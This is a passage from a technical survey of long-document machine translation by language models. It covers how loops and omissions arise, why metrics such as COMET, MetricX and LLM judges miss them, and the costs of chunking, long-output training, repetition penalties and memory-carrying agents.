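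| Model | Share translated as whole documents |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% |
| Claude 4 | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B's quality scores therefore mostly reflect its translation of single paragraphs. The remaining 72.9% can't be read as a breakdown rate, because Kocmi and colleagues attribute the failures to lost paragraph breaks as well as limited windows. A complete and accurate translation that merged two paragraphs could count as a failure.

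### Metrics that barely react to missing text

A breakdown can lower a score only if the metric processes the broken part. If a 2,000-token translation starts looping at token 600 and the software cuts it to COMET's 512-token limit, the loop has no effect on the score. Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues ran into such limits when they used metrics to pick the best of up to 32 translations of the same text (*Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation*, 2025). The benefit was stable up to 256 source tokens and then fell rapidly. Many of these metrics have a 512-token limit for the source and translation combined, so a longer source leaves too little room for the translation.

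MetricX, a family of metrics from Google, accepts 1,536 tokens across all its inputs. It was trained on human ratings in which annotators mark errors as minor or major, and its scores run from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst. Wang and colleagues tested it on documents short enough to fit, first deleting one or two sentences from each translation. In a second test, they deleted sentences from the source and reference instead, so that the translation contained text with no source. Comparing the scores with human ratings, they found that MetricX had limited sensitivity to both missing and added text.

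The more text a metric scores at once, the less one missing sentence affects the score. In *MetaDocEval*, Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) removed or repeated about a fifth of the sentences in translations from English into French, Spanish and German, then scored the original and damaged versions with eight metrics, using sliding windows of one to nine sentences. With one-sentence windows, nearly all the metrics scored the original higher in 90% to 100% of cases. This is partly due to the test's design, because a missing sentence misaligns later sentences with their sources.

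Missing sentences are harder to detect in longer windows because more of the surrounding text is intact. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts a language model to list errors, scored the complete translation above one with missing sentences in 93% of cases with three-sentence windows, but in only 75% with nine-sentence windows. Dahan and colleagues ran this metric with GPT-4o mini, a small model, so a stronger one might do better. They recommend windows of about three sentences as a compromise between catching errors within a sentence and catching those that only appear in context.

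Some metrics also penalize harmless changes. When the researchers split sentences in two at a comma without changing the meaning, COMET scored the unsplit version higher in 76% of cases with one-sentence windows and in 89% with longer windows. A model that divides sentences differently from the source can therefore score lower without making an error.

Language models used as judges can read long texts, but they overlook more errors as the text grows. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) gave three models the same translations in pieces that averaged 103, 507 or 2,713 tokens. The models listed significantly fewer errors when the pieces were longer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also ranked translation systems less accurately.

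One possible reason is that models rarely write answers as long as a full list of errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists for whole documents averaged about 300 tokens, while its lists for the separate segments of a document added up to about 1,000. In a sample of ordinary chats, 99% of answers were shorter than 516 tokens.

Domhan and Zhu largely removed this effect by showing the judge the whole document but asking about one translated sentence at a time. However, this method never checks sentences that the translation leaves out, so where possible they prefer to fine-tune the judge on rated translations of different lengths.

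Judges can also be too lenient with gibberish. Mrozinski and colleagues found that a nonsensical translation might be counted as a single major error, while a readable but flawed one has several errors to list. GPT-4o's ratings of the African-language translations had a similar weakness. Mrozinski's group added a category for critical errors, worth 100 points each. This helped, but the method still chose translations poorly.

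### Lower scores for longer texts of equal quality

Some metrics give good translations lower scores just for being long. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored professionally corrected translations from English into ten languages. They scored the first segment of each document (one or two sentences), then the first two together, and so on up to five. Since every segment was considered free of errors, the scores should have stayed level.

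All six metrics tested scored the five-segment passages lower in every language. On a 100-point scale, scores fell by 4 to 8 points with the reference-free version of MetricX-24, depending on the language, and by 5.4 to 13.5 points with a judge based on Qwen3 8B. The metric alone can therefore make scores fall as documents get longer.

This is compatible with the finding that judges list fewer errors in longer texts, if the number of reported errors grows with length but more slowly than the number of actual errors. Suppose a judge lists two errors in each of five paragraphs when it sees them separately, but only six in total when it sees them together. The longer text scores lower because it gets three times the penalty of a single paragraph, even though the judge has missed four of the ten errors it could find.

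Zhang and colleagues trace MetricX's bias to its training data, which contains few long texts without errors. Adjusting for length during training largely removed the bias. With one-sentence windows, MetricX-24's reference-free version preferred translations with repeated sentences, and Dahan's group suggest, as one explanation, that the extra length improved the score. Zhang's experiments cast doubt on this explanation because extra length made the metric's scores worse.

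Comparing two systems on the same documents doesn't remove length bias if their outputs differ in length. Zhang's group also made pairs of translations that two professional annotators judged equally good. For translations out of English, MetricX-24 preferred the shorter version 56% of the time, while a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge preferred the longer one 59% of the time. MetricX-24 could therefore favor a system that drops words, and the Gemini judge could favor one that adds them.

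### How SEGALE scores a whole document

Evaluators can keep the length of the scored text roughly constant by scoring matching sentences instead of whole documents. They then need to know which part of the translation matches which part of the source. SEGALE, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2025, finds the matches automatically. Its name stands for its three steps: segment, align and evaluate.

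First, software splits the translation into sentences. An alignment program, Vecalign, then represents the meaning of each sentence, and of each block of neighbouring sentences, as a list of numbers. It uses these lists to look for the way of pairing source blocks with translated blocks that best matches their meanings. A pair can contain up to 16 sentences in total, so one long source sentence can match several short translated ones.

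Vecalign can also leave a source sentence without a translation, or a translated sentence without a source. Each of these null alignments carries a penalty called the skip cost. If the skip cost is too high, the program pairs unrelated sentences, and if it is too low, the program leaves genuine pairs unmatched.

The best skip cost varies between documents, so SEGALE starts with a fairly high one and lowers it in small steps. When null alignments suddenly multiply or the remaining pairs are suspiciously similar, it stops and goes back one step. Wang's group also used about 130,000 examples to fine-tune the model that represents meaning, so that it could distinguish a full translation from one with a sentence missing or replaced by a neighbour.

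In the last step, a metric such as COMET or MetricX scores each matched pair. Every null alignment gets the worst possible score, 0 for COMET and 25 for MetricX. SEGALE reports the average of all scores along with the null-alignment ratio, the share of alignments that are null.

In the invented translation about the bridge, the version with a large omission keeps two of the five sentences. If COMET gives each of them 0.90, the document scores (0.90 + 0.90 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.36, and the null-alignment ratio is 60%. In general, a document's COMET-based score is

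S = (1 − u)·q,

where u is the null-alignment ratio and q is the average score of the matched pairs. Here q is still 0.90, so the low score comes entirely from the missing text.

A loop can distort both figures. Suppose a translation covers the first two of five source sentences and then repeats the second one 95 more times. If each copy counts as a null alignment, 98 of 100 alignments are null and the score is 0.018. A translation that stops after the second sentence omits just as much of the source but scores 0.36. Counting unmatched source sentences separately from unmatched translated ones would show that both outputs omit the same three sentences.

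### SEGALE compared with human ratings

An older tool, mwerSegmenter, has long been the standard for speech translation. It cuts the output into pieces that differ from the reference sentences by as few words as possible, so it needs a reference and handles synonyms and paraphrases poorly. It has no proper way to leave a sentence unmatched, so it attaches an invented sentence to a neighbouring one.

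Wang and colleagues compared the two on WMT translations from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese, all with human error ratings. They joined the translated sentences into documents and also made three altered versions of the test. The first three columns of figures below show how well COMET agreed with the human ratings under each method. The measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if COMET and the raters order every pair of translations the same way and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

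| Version of the test | True alignments | SEGALE | mwerSegmenter | True null ratio | SEGALE's null ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.287 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 10% of source sentences removed | 0.385 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 10% | 11.2% |
| 10% of translated sentences removed | 0.352 | 0.349 | 0.218 | 10% | 5.8% |
| 10% of neighbouring source sentences merged | 0.310 | 0.307 | 0.261 | 0% | 1.2% |

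SEGALE's advantage was largest when the translation was missing sentences. The version of mwerSegmenter in this test didn't allow empty translations, so it split neighbouring sentences to fill the gaps. How much this hurt its results depended on the language pair. With sentences missing, mwerSegmenter's correlation was only 0.12 for English to German but 0.34 for Japanese to Chinese, close to the 0.37 for true alignments.

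SEGALE measured a null-alignment ratio of only 5.8% when the true figure was 10%, so it may also underestimate how much is missing from real translations. The tests with removed sentences somewhat favour its design, because the researchers gave every removed sentence the worst human rating and SEGALE gives null alignments the worst score. Even with true alignments, the correlations are modest, so better alignment alone would not make these metrics reliable.

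A broader comparison was less favourable to SEGALE. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested 48 metrics and judges on difficult texts, mostly in segments of about 100 to 150 words. Across 14 language pairs, a reference-free version of SEGALE had an average agreement with human ratings of 0.581, compared with 0.672 for chrF, a much simpler metric that uses a reference. But SEGALE is designed to align long documents, and segments this short need little alignment, so the result is weak evidence about how well it finds missing pages.

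In the same comparison, GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge was among the best at ranking whole translation systems but placed well below chrF at scoring individual segments. Detecting breakdowns requires identifying individual bad outputs, so a judge's success at ranking systems isn't enough. According to WMT (2026), the next edition of the task again uses long segments and focuses on judging quality in context.

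SEGALE also can't flag a phrase missing from the middle of a sentence, because the rest of the sentence still has a match. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) aligns individual words across whole documents to find added and omitted text. Constraints based on document structure improved omission detection by 0.055 for Japanese to Chinese and 0.036 for English to German, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gains for added text were smaller.

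### The book test

Wang and colleagues used SEGALE to evaluate seven open models' English translations of a Chinese novel. They cut the book into pieces of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and each model translated every piece in one pass. For most models, quality dropped sharply at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. The null-alignment ratio rose at the same time, which indicates that lost or invented text caused much of the drop. Qwen2.5 72B was far more stable, and its translations improved slightly as the pieces grew to 4,000 tokens.

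Dividing the score S by (1 − u), where u is the null-alignment ratio, separates the causes because it gives the average score of the matched pairs alone. Suppose a model scores 0.78 at 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 3%, and 0.48 at 8,000 tokens with a ratio of 40%. The matched pairs average 0.80 at both lengths, so the text the model does translate is translated as well as before. If the ratio had stayed at 3% while the score fell to 0.48, the matched pairs would average only 0.49, and the problem would be poor translation throughout.

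The test covers only one book and one translation direction, so the exact length at which each model failed may not apply elsewhere. EuroLLM's result is also harder to interpret because the model could generate at most 4,000 tokens, so it could not have finished an 8,000-token piece if the translation needed more than that. The other models could generate about 8,000 tokens. SEGALE alone doesn't show whether a model stopped by itself or reached its limit.

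### Controls that narrow down the cause

Translating the same text in short chunks shows whether the text itself is too hard for the model. If the model translates the chunks well but does poorly on the whole text in a single pass, length is the likely cause. If both translations are poor, the model probably lacks skill in the language or subject. The paired tests on TED talks used this comparison.

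A single-pass translation that scores a point or two lower in BLEU than a sentence-by-sentence one may simply be worded more freely, so a difference that small is not evidence of a breakdown. *Fine-Grained and Multi-Dimensional Metrics for Document-Level Machine Translation* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that BLEU often favoured sentence-by-sentence translation although GPT-4 judged single-pass translation better. GPT-4 may have biases of its own, so neither score is conclusive.

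Comparing a model before and after context extension, as suggested earlier for loops, works for other breakdowns too. If both versions fail equally often at the same lengths, the extension probably isn't the cause.

Evaluators also need to translate each document several times with different random seeds, which determine the tokens the software samples. In experiments by Mrozinski and colleagues, choosing the better of two translations by the same model raised the average score on BLEURT, a learned metric, by 2.0 points, and choosing the best of 32 raised it by 5.1. One model's outputs can therefore differ by more than the two-point gap between systems A and B.

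Repeated runs also show whether failures are tied to particular documents. Suppose a model translates 20 documents five times each and 10 of the 100 outputs break down. If those 10 are all five runs of two documents, something in those documents probably causes the failures. If they are single runs of ten different documents, random sampling is a more likely cause. One run per document can't distinguish these cases. It is also more likely to miss occasional failures. If a document's translation breaks down one time in ten, one run has a 10% chance of showing it, and five runs have a 41% chance.

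Finally, people should read a sample of the outputs, and what they are asked to judge matters. For *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) made incoherent documents by mixing segments from several English-to-Korean translation systems. Ten professional translators scored each segment with the whole document in view. They gave the coherent documents an average of 86.1 out of 100 and the mixed ones 86.9. Fourteen automatic metrics also scored the two kinds about equally.

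Readers could see the difference when asked about it directly. In another test, three people compared matching passages, one from a coherent document and one from a mixed document, and were asked which read like the work of a single translator. They chose the coherent passage in 87.3% of trials. Kim and colleagues conclude that the usual rating method gives people no way to record such problems.

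A translation of mixed quality is not a breakdown. A missing page is, but it would be much harder to notice than a loop because every remaining segment could still score well. Readers checking for breakdowns should therefore answer direct questions, such as whether every part of the source appears in the translation and where the text first stops being a translation. They shouldn't know which system or setting produced the translation.

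### Wrong settings that look like model failures

One sign of a wrong setting is that outputs fail at the same token count in every document, especially near a common limit such as 4,096 or 8,192. The content at that point differs between documents, so it is unlikely to be the cause.

An output limit is the easiest setting to check, because evaluators can raise it and translate the document again. A higher limit won't help if the model rarely stops by itself. The NLLB model that Mrozinski's group tested had difficulty producing a stop token, so its faulty outputs often ran to the limit.

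Another setting to check is the sliding attention window, which limits each layer of a model to attending to the most recent tokens. With a window of 4,096, a model translating a long document may be unable to attend directly to the source sentence it needs, although information can still pass through several layers. The model in *Gibberish / Sliding Window* had this setting. The user who suspected the setting recalled similar trouble with models based on the first version of Mistral 7B, and noted that the next version had turned it off. Neither user reported trying the model with a different setting, which would have tested this suspicion.

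Errors in preparing the training data are harder to find, because the model actually learns the wrong thing. *H.P. Lovecraft fine-tunes*, from Forgather, a toolkit for training language models, describes one that took a long time to find. The developers fine-tuned five versions of Mistral and Llama models on Lovecraft's stories, supposedly with texts of 16,384 tokens, then measured how well the models predicted an unseen long story. In all five, the loss spiked by 2 to 3 nats every 4,096 tokens.

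The base model had no such spikes, so fine-tuning must have introduced them. The developers first suspected the sliding window and tried to train models with and without it, but the software looked for the setting under the wrong name and ignored it. The two versions were therefore identical, and their matching behavior couldn't show whether the window was responsible.

Next, they suspected RoPE because, with a base of 10,000, some of its dimension pairs complete a turn about every 4,096 tokens. To test this, they trained models with bases from 5,000 to 500,000. If RoPE were the cause, the distance between spikes should have ranged from about 2,500 to 64,000 tokens, but it stayed at 4,096. For a time, they also blamed the boundaries between stories that the software had packed into one training text.

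A line of code added after months of testing other theories showed that the software was actually using a maximum text length of 4,096 tokens. The training command and the processed configuration file both specified 16,384, but that value never reached the program that cut up the texts. The software then padded or joined the 4,096-token pieces to fill 16,384 tokens, so the data looked long enough. As an explanation for the spikes, this fits their constant spacing well, but the log does not include a model retrained with the correct length to confirm that they disappear.

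Without this discovery, the developers might have concluded that fine-tuning on 16,384-token texts doesn't work, even though they had never tried it. Forgather advises checking what the software actually does instead of trusting the configuration file. For training, this means counting the tokens in each text just before it enters the model and looking for breaks at regular intervals. For a translation test, it means checking that the last sentence of the source reached the model.

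## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Translating a long document in chunks is the most dependable way to prevent loops and omissions, but it works by avoiding long generations and doesn't make the model better at them. Training on long outputs can make it better, though this sometimes weakens its other abilities. Repetition penalties need no training, but a setting strong enough to stop loops can damage correct text.

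### Cutting documents into even chunks

The simplest way to chunk a document is to fill each chunk up to a limit. With a limit of 512 tokens, a document of 44 sentences with 25 tokens each gives chunks of 500, 500 and 100 tokens. The model may rarely have seen a chunk as short as the last one in training. In *Doc2FRC*, Wang and colleagues instead aim for chunks of 256 to 512 tokens. Their algorithm would cut the same document into chunks of 375, 375 and 350 tokens.

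The algorithm gives a chunk of l tokens a penalty of (l − 384)², because 384 is the middle of the range. For each sentence, in order, it tries every possible chunk that ends there and adds that chunk's penalty to that of the lowest-penalty division of the earlier text. In the example, three chunks have a total penalty of 9² + 9² + 34² = 1,318, while four chunks of 275 tokens would have a total of 47,524. If no division keeps every chunk in range, as with a document of 200 tokens, the algorithm allows up to eight exceptions and makes them as small as possible. A single sentence of more than 512 tokens becomes its own chunk.

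Training and testing use the same range of lengths, so the model receives both a news article and a whole book in pieces of a familiar length. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and a 7-billion-parameter Tower model on talks, novels, news and parliamentary debates, either as whole documents or in chunks. In the chunked version below, the model also sees the source text of the previous chunk. They compared chunking with three changes to the position numbers in whole-document training. The TED scores are averages over translation into and out of English.

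| Model and training | TED d-BLEU | TED outputs with repetition | Novels d-BLEU | News d-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, whole documents | 25.8 | 5.75% | 26.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen, with linear interpolation | 36.4 | 1.34% | 26.1 | 39.8 |
| Qwen, chunks | 42.8 | 1.07% | 26.6 | 39.2 |
| Tower, whole documents | 25.8 | 13.64% | 25.1 | 37.7 |
| Tower, with random shifts | 31.0 | 8.83% | 26.5 | 41.1 |
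| Tower, with uniform positions | 35.0 | 7.36% | 26.3 | 41.5 |
| Tower, chunks | 53.2 | 1.07% | 27.2 | 41.9 |

Chunking helped most where whole-document translation got stuck repeating text. On the novels, no method produced repetitive text, and scores hardly differed between methods. Neither interpolation nor chunking helped Qwen on the news articles, where its translations had no repetition to begin with.

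Chunking can also help without further training. Before fine-tuning, Tower scored 6.5 when it translated whole talks out of English and 32.2 when it translated them in chunks. Like TowerBase, it had learned translation from single sentences.

The gain from interpolation is harder to explain. Qwen had a 32,000-token window here, and the talks average about 1,650 English words, so the RoPE angles were already within the range covered in training. Dividing all positions by four may have helped by reducing the encoded distance to faraway source sentences, bringing it into a range that was more common in training.

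But the Tower results suggest that chance differences between training runs may be large on this test, especially if a few runaway outputs can pull down the pooled score. Random shifts and uniform positions leave the distances between tokens unchanged, so they should hardly matter with RoPE, yet d-BLEU rose by 5 and 9 points. The researchers resampled documents for their significance tests but did not repeat the training, so the tests don't rule out chance differences between runs.

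Tower's score of 53.2 also overstates the benefit. It includes 66.8 for translation into English, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 49.7, although their COMET scores were nearly equal (86.5 and 86.2). The training data contains other TED material, so the model may have learned some of the English wording directly. Tower still has higher COMET scores with chunks than with whole-document training, at 86.5 to 75.5 into English and 84.8 to 82.5 out of it.

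Making the chunks even helped only a little. With even chunks, Tower scored 39.5 translating out of English and 66.8 translating into it, compared with 39.1 and 65.6 for ten-sentence chunks and 38.7 and 65.0 for chunks filled up to 512 tokens. It mattered more that the test chunks had the same range as the training chunks. When they did, the chunk-trained models scored best, and joining chapters into whole books hardly affected their scores.

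### The cost in consistency

A model that translates one chunk at a time doesn't have access to its translations of a name in earlier chunks. Wang and colleagues measured name consistency by taking each name that occurs at least twice in the reference and calculating how often the model used its most frequent translation of that name. If a character's name occurs ten times and the model writes "Wang Fei" six times, its consistency is 60%. Models trained with access to the full preceding document were more consistent than the chunked ones, even where the chunked ones had higher BLEU scores.

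Giving the model its translation of the previous chunk restores some consistency. For Tower, this raised the score from 79.8 to 83.7 on the novels, which repeat many character names, and from 84.5 to 85.7 on the news articles. But the model then has to translate the chunks in order, whereas it can translate them in parallel when the context is only source text. Decoding took about 2.5 times as long.

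Giving the model its earlier translations as context also lets a breakdown spread. In translations of TED talks out of English, 22 chunks contained repetition. Of the 19 that were followed by another chunk, 17 passed the failure on. One Chinese translation began repeating in the third of eleven chunks and never recovered. With only source text as context, the model would have started the fourth chunk without the loop in its context.

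### Why whole documents can make worse training data

O'Brien, Malik and colleagues (2025) found in *DocHPLT* that training on whole documents can produce worse translations than training on ten-sentence chunks, although whole documents should help if models break down because they learned from short texts. Their dataset contains 124 million pairs of web documents in English and 50 other languages. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 1,000 documents per language, cut into pieces of different lengths. They kept the total number of training tokens the same, and at test time the models always translated whole documents in a single pass.

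These are Llama's BLEU scores for translation from English:

| Training text | Finnish | Icelandic | Korean | Malayalam | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 7.2 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Two sentences | 10.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 16.4 | 14.1 |
| Five sentences | 15.0 | 25.8 | 18.1 | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| Ten sentences | 17.0 | 32.1 | 21.6 | 15.9 | 18.0 |
| Whole document | 12.2 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 14.5 | 13.6 |

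Training on ten-sentence chunks worked better than training on whole documents for both models in all five languages. On a second test set with shorter documents, there was no clear trend between one and ten sentences, but whole-document training again did worse than ten-sentence chunks in every case.

This seems to conflict with the book-translation experiments by Li's group, where a model tuned on longer documents did much better on 32,000-token passages. The results may differ because of the amount of training data and the length of the test documents. A fixed number of tokens contains far fewer whole documents than chunks, so a model tuned on whole documents gets fewer examples of starting and finishing a translation. The English test documents averaged only about 600 to 800 words, so tuning on ten-sentence chunks may have been enough to prepare a model for them.

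O'Brien and colleagues do not report how often the outputs looped or stopped early, so the reason for the lower scores is uncertain. Their result does show that when data is limited, training on medium-length examples can teach a model more than training on examples as long as the test texts. Longer examples are probably necessary when the documents are many times longer than the chunks.

### Training models to write more

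Bai's experiments showed that the length of a model's longest output depends on the longest answers in its fine-tuning data, so adding longer answers is an obvious remedy. In *PIC*, Que and Rong (2025) fine-tuned three models on 6,000 long-form examples from the LongWriter project. Llama 3.1 8B's average answer to open-ended writing requests grew from 1,041 to 4,342 words, and a judging model rated the answers' quality higher.

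The training made the model much worse at other tasks. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 66.2 to 46.5, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 80.6 to 64.8. The training data contained only long-form requests, so mixing in ordinary ones might have prevented some of this loss. In another of the three models, GLM-4 9B, the share of corrupted outputs (repetitive ones that usually didn't reach an end-of-text token) rose from 2% to 15%.

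Que and Rong also lengthened outputs without training, by making earlier text appear closer to the model than it is. Position interpolation, which divides every position by a constant, worked badly, corrupting 77% of Llama's outputs with a divisor of 4. Raising the RoPE base worked better, as did compressing only the positions in the middle of the text, which leaves the first 4 and last 200 tokens at their normal spacing.

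| Llama 3.1 8B setting | Average words | Corrupted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Base unchanged | 1,021 | 1.6% |
| Base multiplied by 4 | 1,523 | 7.3% |
| Base multiplied by 16 | 1,802 | 34.1% |
| Middle compressed by 4 | 1,381 | 0.8% |
| Middle compressed by 16 | 1,938 | 24.4% |

The researchers put the usable gain in length at about 50%. Quadrupling the base lengthened Llama's answers by roughly that much, but the other two models' answers by only 17% to 20%. Lowering the base to a third shortened Llama's answers to 771 words. The model therefore seems to use position to estimate how much it has already written. This could also explain why Qwen2.5-Math wrote longer answers when Yang's group raised its base without further training.

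Combining the two approaches reduced some of the side effects. When Que and Rong compressed the middle positions during both fine-tuning and use, Llama's outputs averaged 5,033 words, and GLM's share of corrupted outputs was 3% instead of 15%. With normal positions, Llama scored 54.8 on MMLU, still well below the original 66.2.

None of these tests involved translation. Delaying the end-of-text token could help a model that stops too early, but a translation should end when the source does. If a model already tends to loop, the delay would probably make it worse.

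Reinforcement learning is another way to train models for long outputs. The model writes complete answers and learns from their scores, so it trains on its own text, unlike in teacher forcing. *ACE-RL* (2025) describes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on long examples as the two main approaches. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning clearly outperformed fine-tuning on long writing tasks.

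One score for thousands of tokens does little to identify which paragraph was bad, a problem that *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) describes as increasingly sparse feedback. Bad passages could be easier to find in translation, because evaluators can match each passage to its source and score it separately.

### When repetition penalties damage correct text

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most common kind divides positive scores by a constant. With a constant of 1.3, a score of 10 drops to 7.7, which makes the token about ten times less likely relative to unpenalized tokens.

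If "the" had a probability of 0.5 and none of the competing tokens had appeared before, the penalty would lower its probability to 0.09. A token in an established loop, with a probability of 0.999, would fall only to 0.99, and greedy decoding would still choose it. The exact effect depends on the size of the model's scores, but the penalty generally affects uncertain choices most, so it is more likely to prevent a loop than to end one.

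Other penalties subtract a fixed amount from a word's score. A presence penalty does this once if the word has already appeared, and a frequency penalty does it for every earlier occurrence. With a frequency penalty of 0.1, a word that has occurred 100 times loses 10 points, which makes it about 22,000 times less likely. The damage therefore grows with the length of the text and mainly affects common words. A third method forbids repeating any n-gram. With four-word n-grams, a translation could mention "the European Central Bank" only once.

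*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) points out that these methods can't distinguish harmless reuse from the start of a loop. A setting strong enough to prevent long loops often suppresses tokens the text needs.

Lazaridis and colleagues found that a repetition penalty of 1.15 or more reduced loops in several cases. But at 1.30, it broke code generation in one of the Gemma 4 models they tested. In 22 of 30 attempts to write a Rust program, the output ran to the maximum length while its syntax got steadily worse. Code has to reuse keywords and brackets, so the penalty pushed the model to invent alternatives. It also changed the stock phrase "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus".

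DRY, the method in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, is more selective. It checks whether the most recent tokens match an earlier passage, then penalises the token that came next in that passage. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. If it starts at 0.8 and is multiplied by 1.75 for each further token, it reaches 4.3 after three more matching tokens and 215 after ten. The model can therefore repeat a two-word name with little penalty, but a verbatim loop soon becomes almost impossible.

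A long treaty title or a song's refrain would still trigger the penalty, because DRY doesn't check whether the source repeats too. DRY could also miss loops with changing numbers, such as the "Volans" list. Even when a penalty stops a loop, the model may not return to the right place in the source, so a penalised translation still needs a check for missing text.

*LZ Penalty* (2025), which proposes another repetition penalty, documents a loop by Gemini 2.5 Pro in ordinary use, in the coding tool Cursor.

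### How context extension can harm short texts

Extending a context window can make a model worse at short-text tasks it already did well. This can also affect long documents translated in chunks, because each chunk is a short text. *LongReD* identifies two causes of this decline.

Extending a model's context window can change its internal representations, and this drift may be one reason extended models score lower on MMLU. One study compared the hidden states of an original and an extended version of Llama 3 8B on the same 8,192-token texts. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token, and a similarity of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. Changing the RoPE base for a 128,000-token window reduced the average similarity to 0.83, and training on long texts raised it only to 0.94. Extended models with higher similarity generally kept more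 of their original MMLU score, although this correlation doesn't prove that drift caused the loss.

The other cause is forgetting. During training on long texts, scores on four short-text tests recovered from the change of base, mostly within the first 32 steps, and then gradually declined. If drift from the new positions were the only problem, the scores should have kept improving with more training.

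Replay, which mixes short texts into the training data, gave inconsistent results. Replacing half of the long texts with texts of 8,000 tokens improved all four scores, including MMLU (from 62.0 to 62.5) and a test of everyday physical reasoning (from 74.1 to 78.2). In a larger comparison with a different mix of texts, replay also improved Llama's commonsense scores but cut its reading comprehension score from 61.0 to 34.7. The cause of this drop is unclear, and Mistral 7B's reading comprehension score rose under a similar mix.

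LongReD trains the extended model to reproduce the original model's hidden states in a few selected layers on texts of 1,024 tokens. It also gives the extended model short texts with skipped positions and trains its last layer to match the original's output for the same texts with normal positions. Ordinary training on long texts continues alongside both.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, whose original short-text average was 55.2. For LongReD, it gives the version with the better overall average at each window size.

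| Training | Short texts, 32K window | RULER, 32K window | Short texts, 128K window | RULER, 128K window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts only | 51.0 | 82.8 | 50.1 | 69.7 |
| Mixed lengths | 45.9 | 85.0 | 43.3 | 69.6 |
| LongReD | 54.9 | 85.0 | 53.9 | 68.4 |

With a 32,000-token window, LongReD preserved 99.4% of the model's average short-text score, while training on long texts alone preserved 92.5%. With a 128,000-token window, recovering short-text performance lowered the RULER score by about a point. Mistral 7B lost more short-text performance, keeping 93% of its average score with LongReD and 80% with training on long texts alone.

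Training only the attention parts of Llama is simpler than LongReD and came close to it, scoring 85.9 on RULER and 39.2 on coding, compared with LongReD's 85.0 and 39.9. The loss of short-text ability may also shrink with more training. The LongReD runs used a billion tokens, and the paper cites earlier work in which some short-text abilities survived or even improved after more than 100 billion. These tests don't measure long outputs, so they can't show whether preserving short-text ability also prevents loops.

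### Agents that carry a memory between chunks

A translation agent breaks the work into several calls to a language model and passes notes from one chunk to the next. *Agentic AI Translate* (2026), a prototype, passes on a list of established terms, a summary of 50 to 150 words and the previous chunk. The only evidence that this works is an informal observation that the list kept recurring names consistent.

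*LOONG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more selective memory. Its agent translates about five sentences at a time and stores summaries, translated sentence pairs, and names with their translations. For each new segment, it retrieves the four most similar summaries and sentence pairs, plus any known names that occur in the text. The model then reasons about which of these will help and discards the rest.

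To train this selection, the researchers had the model choose notes in seven ways, translated the segment five times with each choice, and compared the average COMET scores. The model then learned to prefer the best choice over the worst, and also to prefer the best translations.

The benefit of LOONG depended on the underlying model. On news translation out of English, Llama 3.1 8B's average across two COMET scores and GPT-4.1's ratings rose from 74.6 when it translated each segment in isolation to 80.2 with LOONG. Qwen3 14B's average rose only from 84.4 to 85.3. Training on COMET may have inflated the COMET scores, but GPT-4.1's ratings also rose.

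LOONG can also detect some breakdowns as they happen. It numbers the sentences in each segment and checks that the translation has matching numbered sentences. If they don't match, it splits the segment in half and tries again, down to single sentences. This catches a missing sentence or an early stop, but not a wrong translation with the right number of sentences.

Using Qwen3 8B, the agent translated the first 12 chapters of the Chinese novel *Journey to the West* into Portuguese, about 52,000 words. A rival system that kept every earlier segment in one conversation exceeded the context limit after about 160 lines. This comparison shows the value of selective memory, but neither system was translating the whole text in a single pass.

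Agents may add little when the document is short and the model is capable. In *Doc2FRC*, Wang and colleagues compared single-pass translation by GPT-4.1 mini with DelTA, an earlier agent, using the same model for both. On news articles of about 1,100 words, single-pass translation scored 44.7 in d-BLEU and 89.8 in COMET, and DelTA scored 44.5 and 89.9.

An agent also needs more model calls per segment to choose notes, translate and update its memory. That memory can preserve mistakes as well as good translations. Wang and colleagues found that LOONG largely ignored irrelevant sentences from other documents, but they did not test it with a corrupted translation in its memory.

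### Repairing the model or avoiding long generations

The remedies act on different causes, so they aren't interchangeable:

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Does it repair the model? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Little practice with long translations, errors that build up | No, it avoids long generations | Less consistent terms |
| Agent with memory | Context lost between chunks | No, it avoids long generations | More calls, and errors can spread |
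| Training on long outputs | Little practice with long outputs | Yes | Long examples, possible loss of other skills |
| Rescaling positions, with training | Unfamiliar positions | Yes | Possible harm to short texts |
| Compressing positions, without training | Stopping too early | No, it changes how the model runs | More loops at strong settings |
| Repetition penalty | Self-reinforcing repetition | No, it suppresses the symptom | Damage to correct repetition |
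| LongReD or replay | Harm caused by context extension | Partly, it preserves short-text ability | Extra training, uneven results |

STRING, which mainly improves retrieval, and LoopGuard, which may remove source text that a translator needs, also act only while the model runs.

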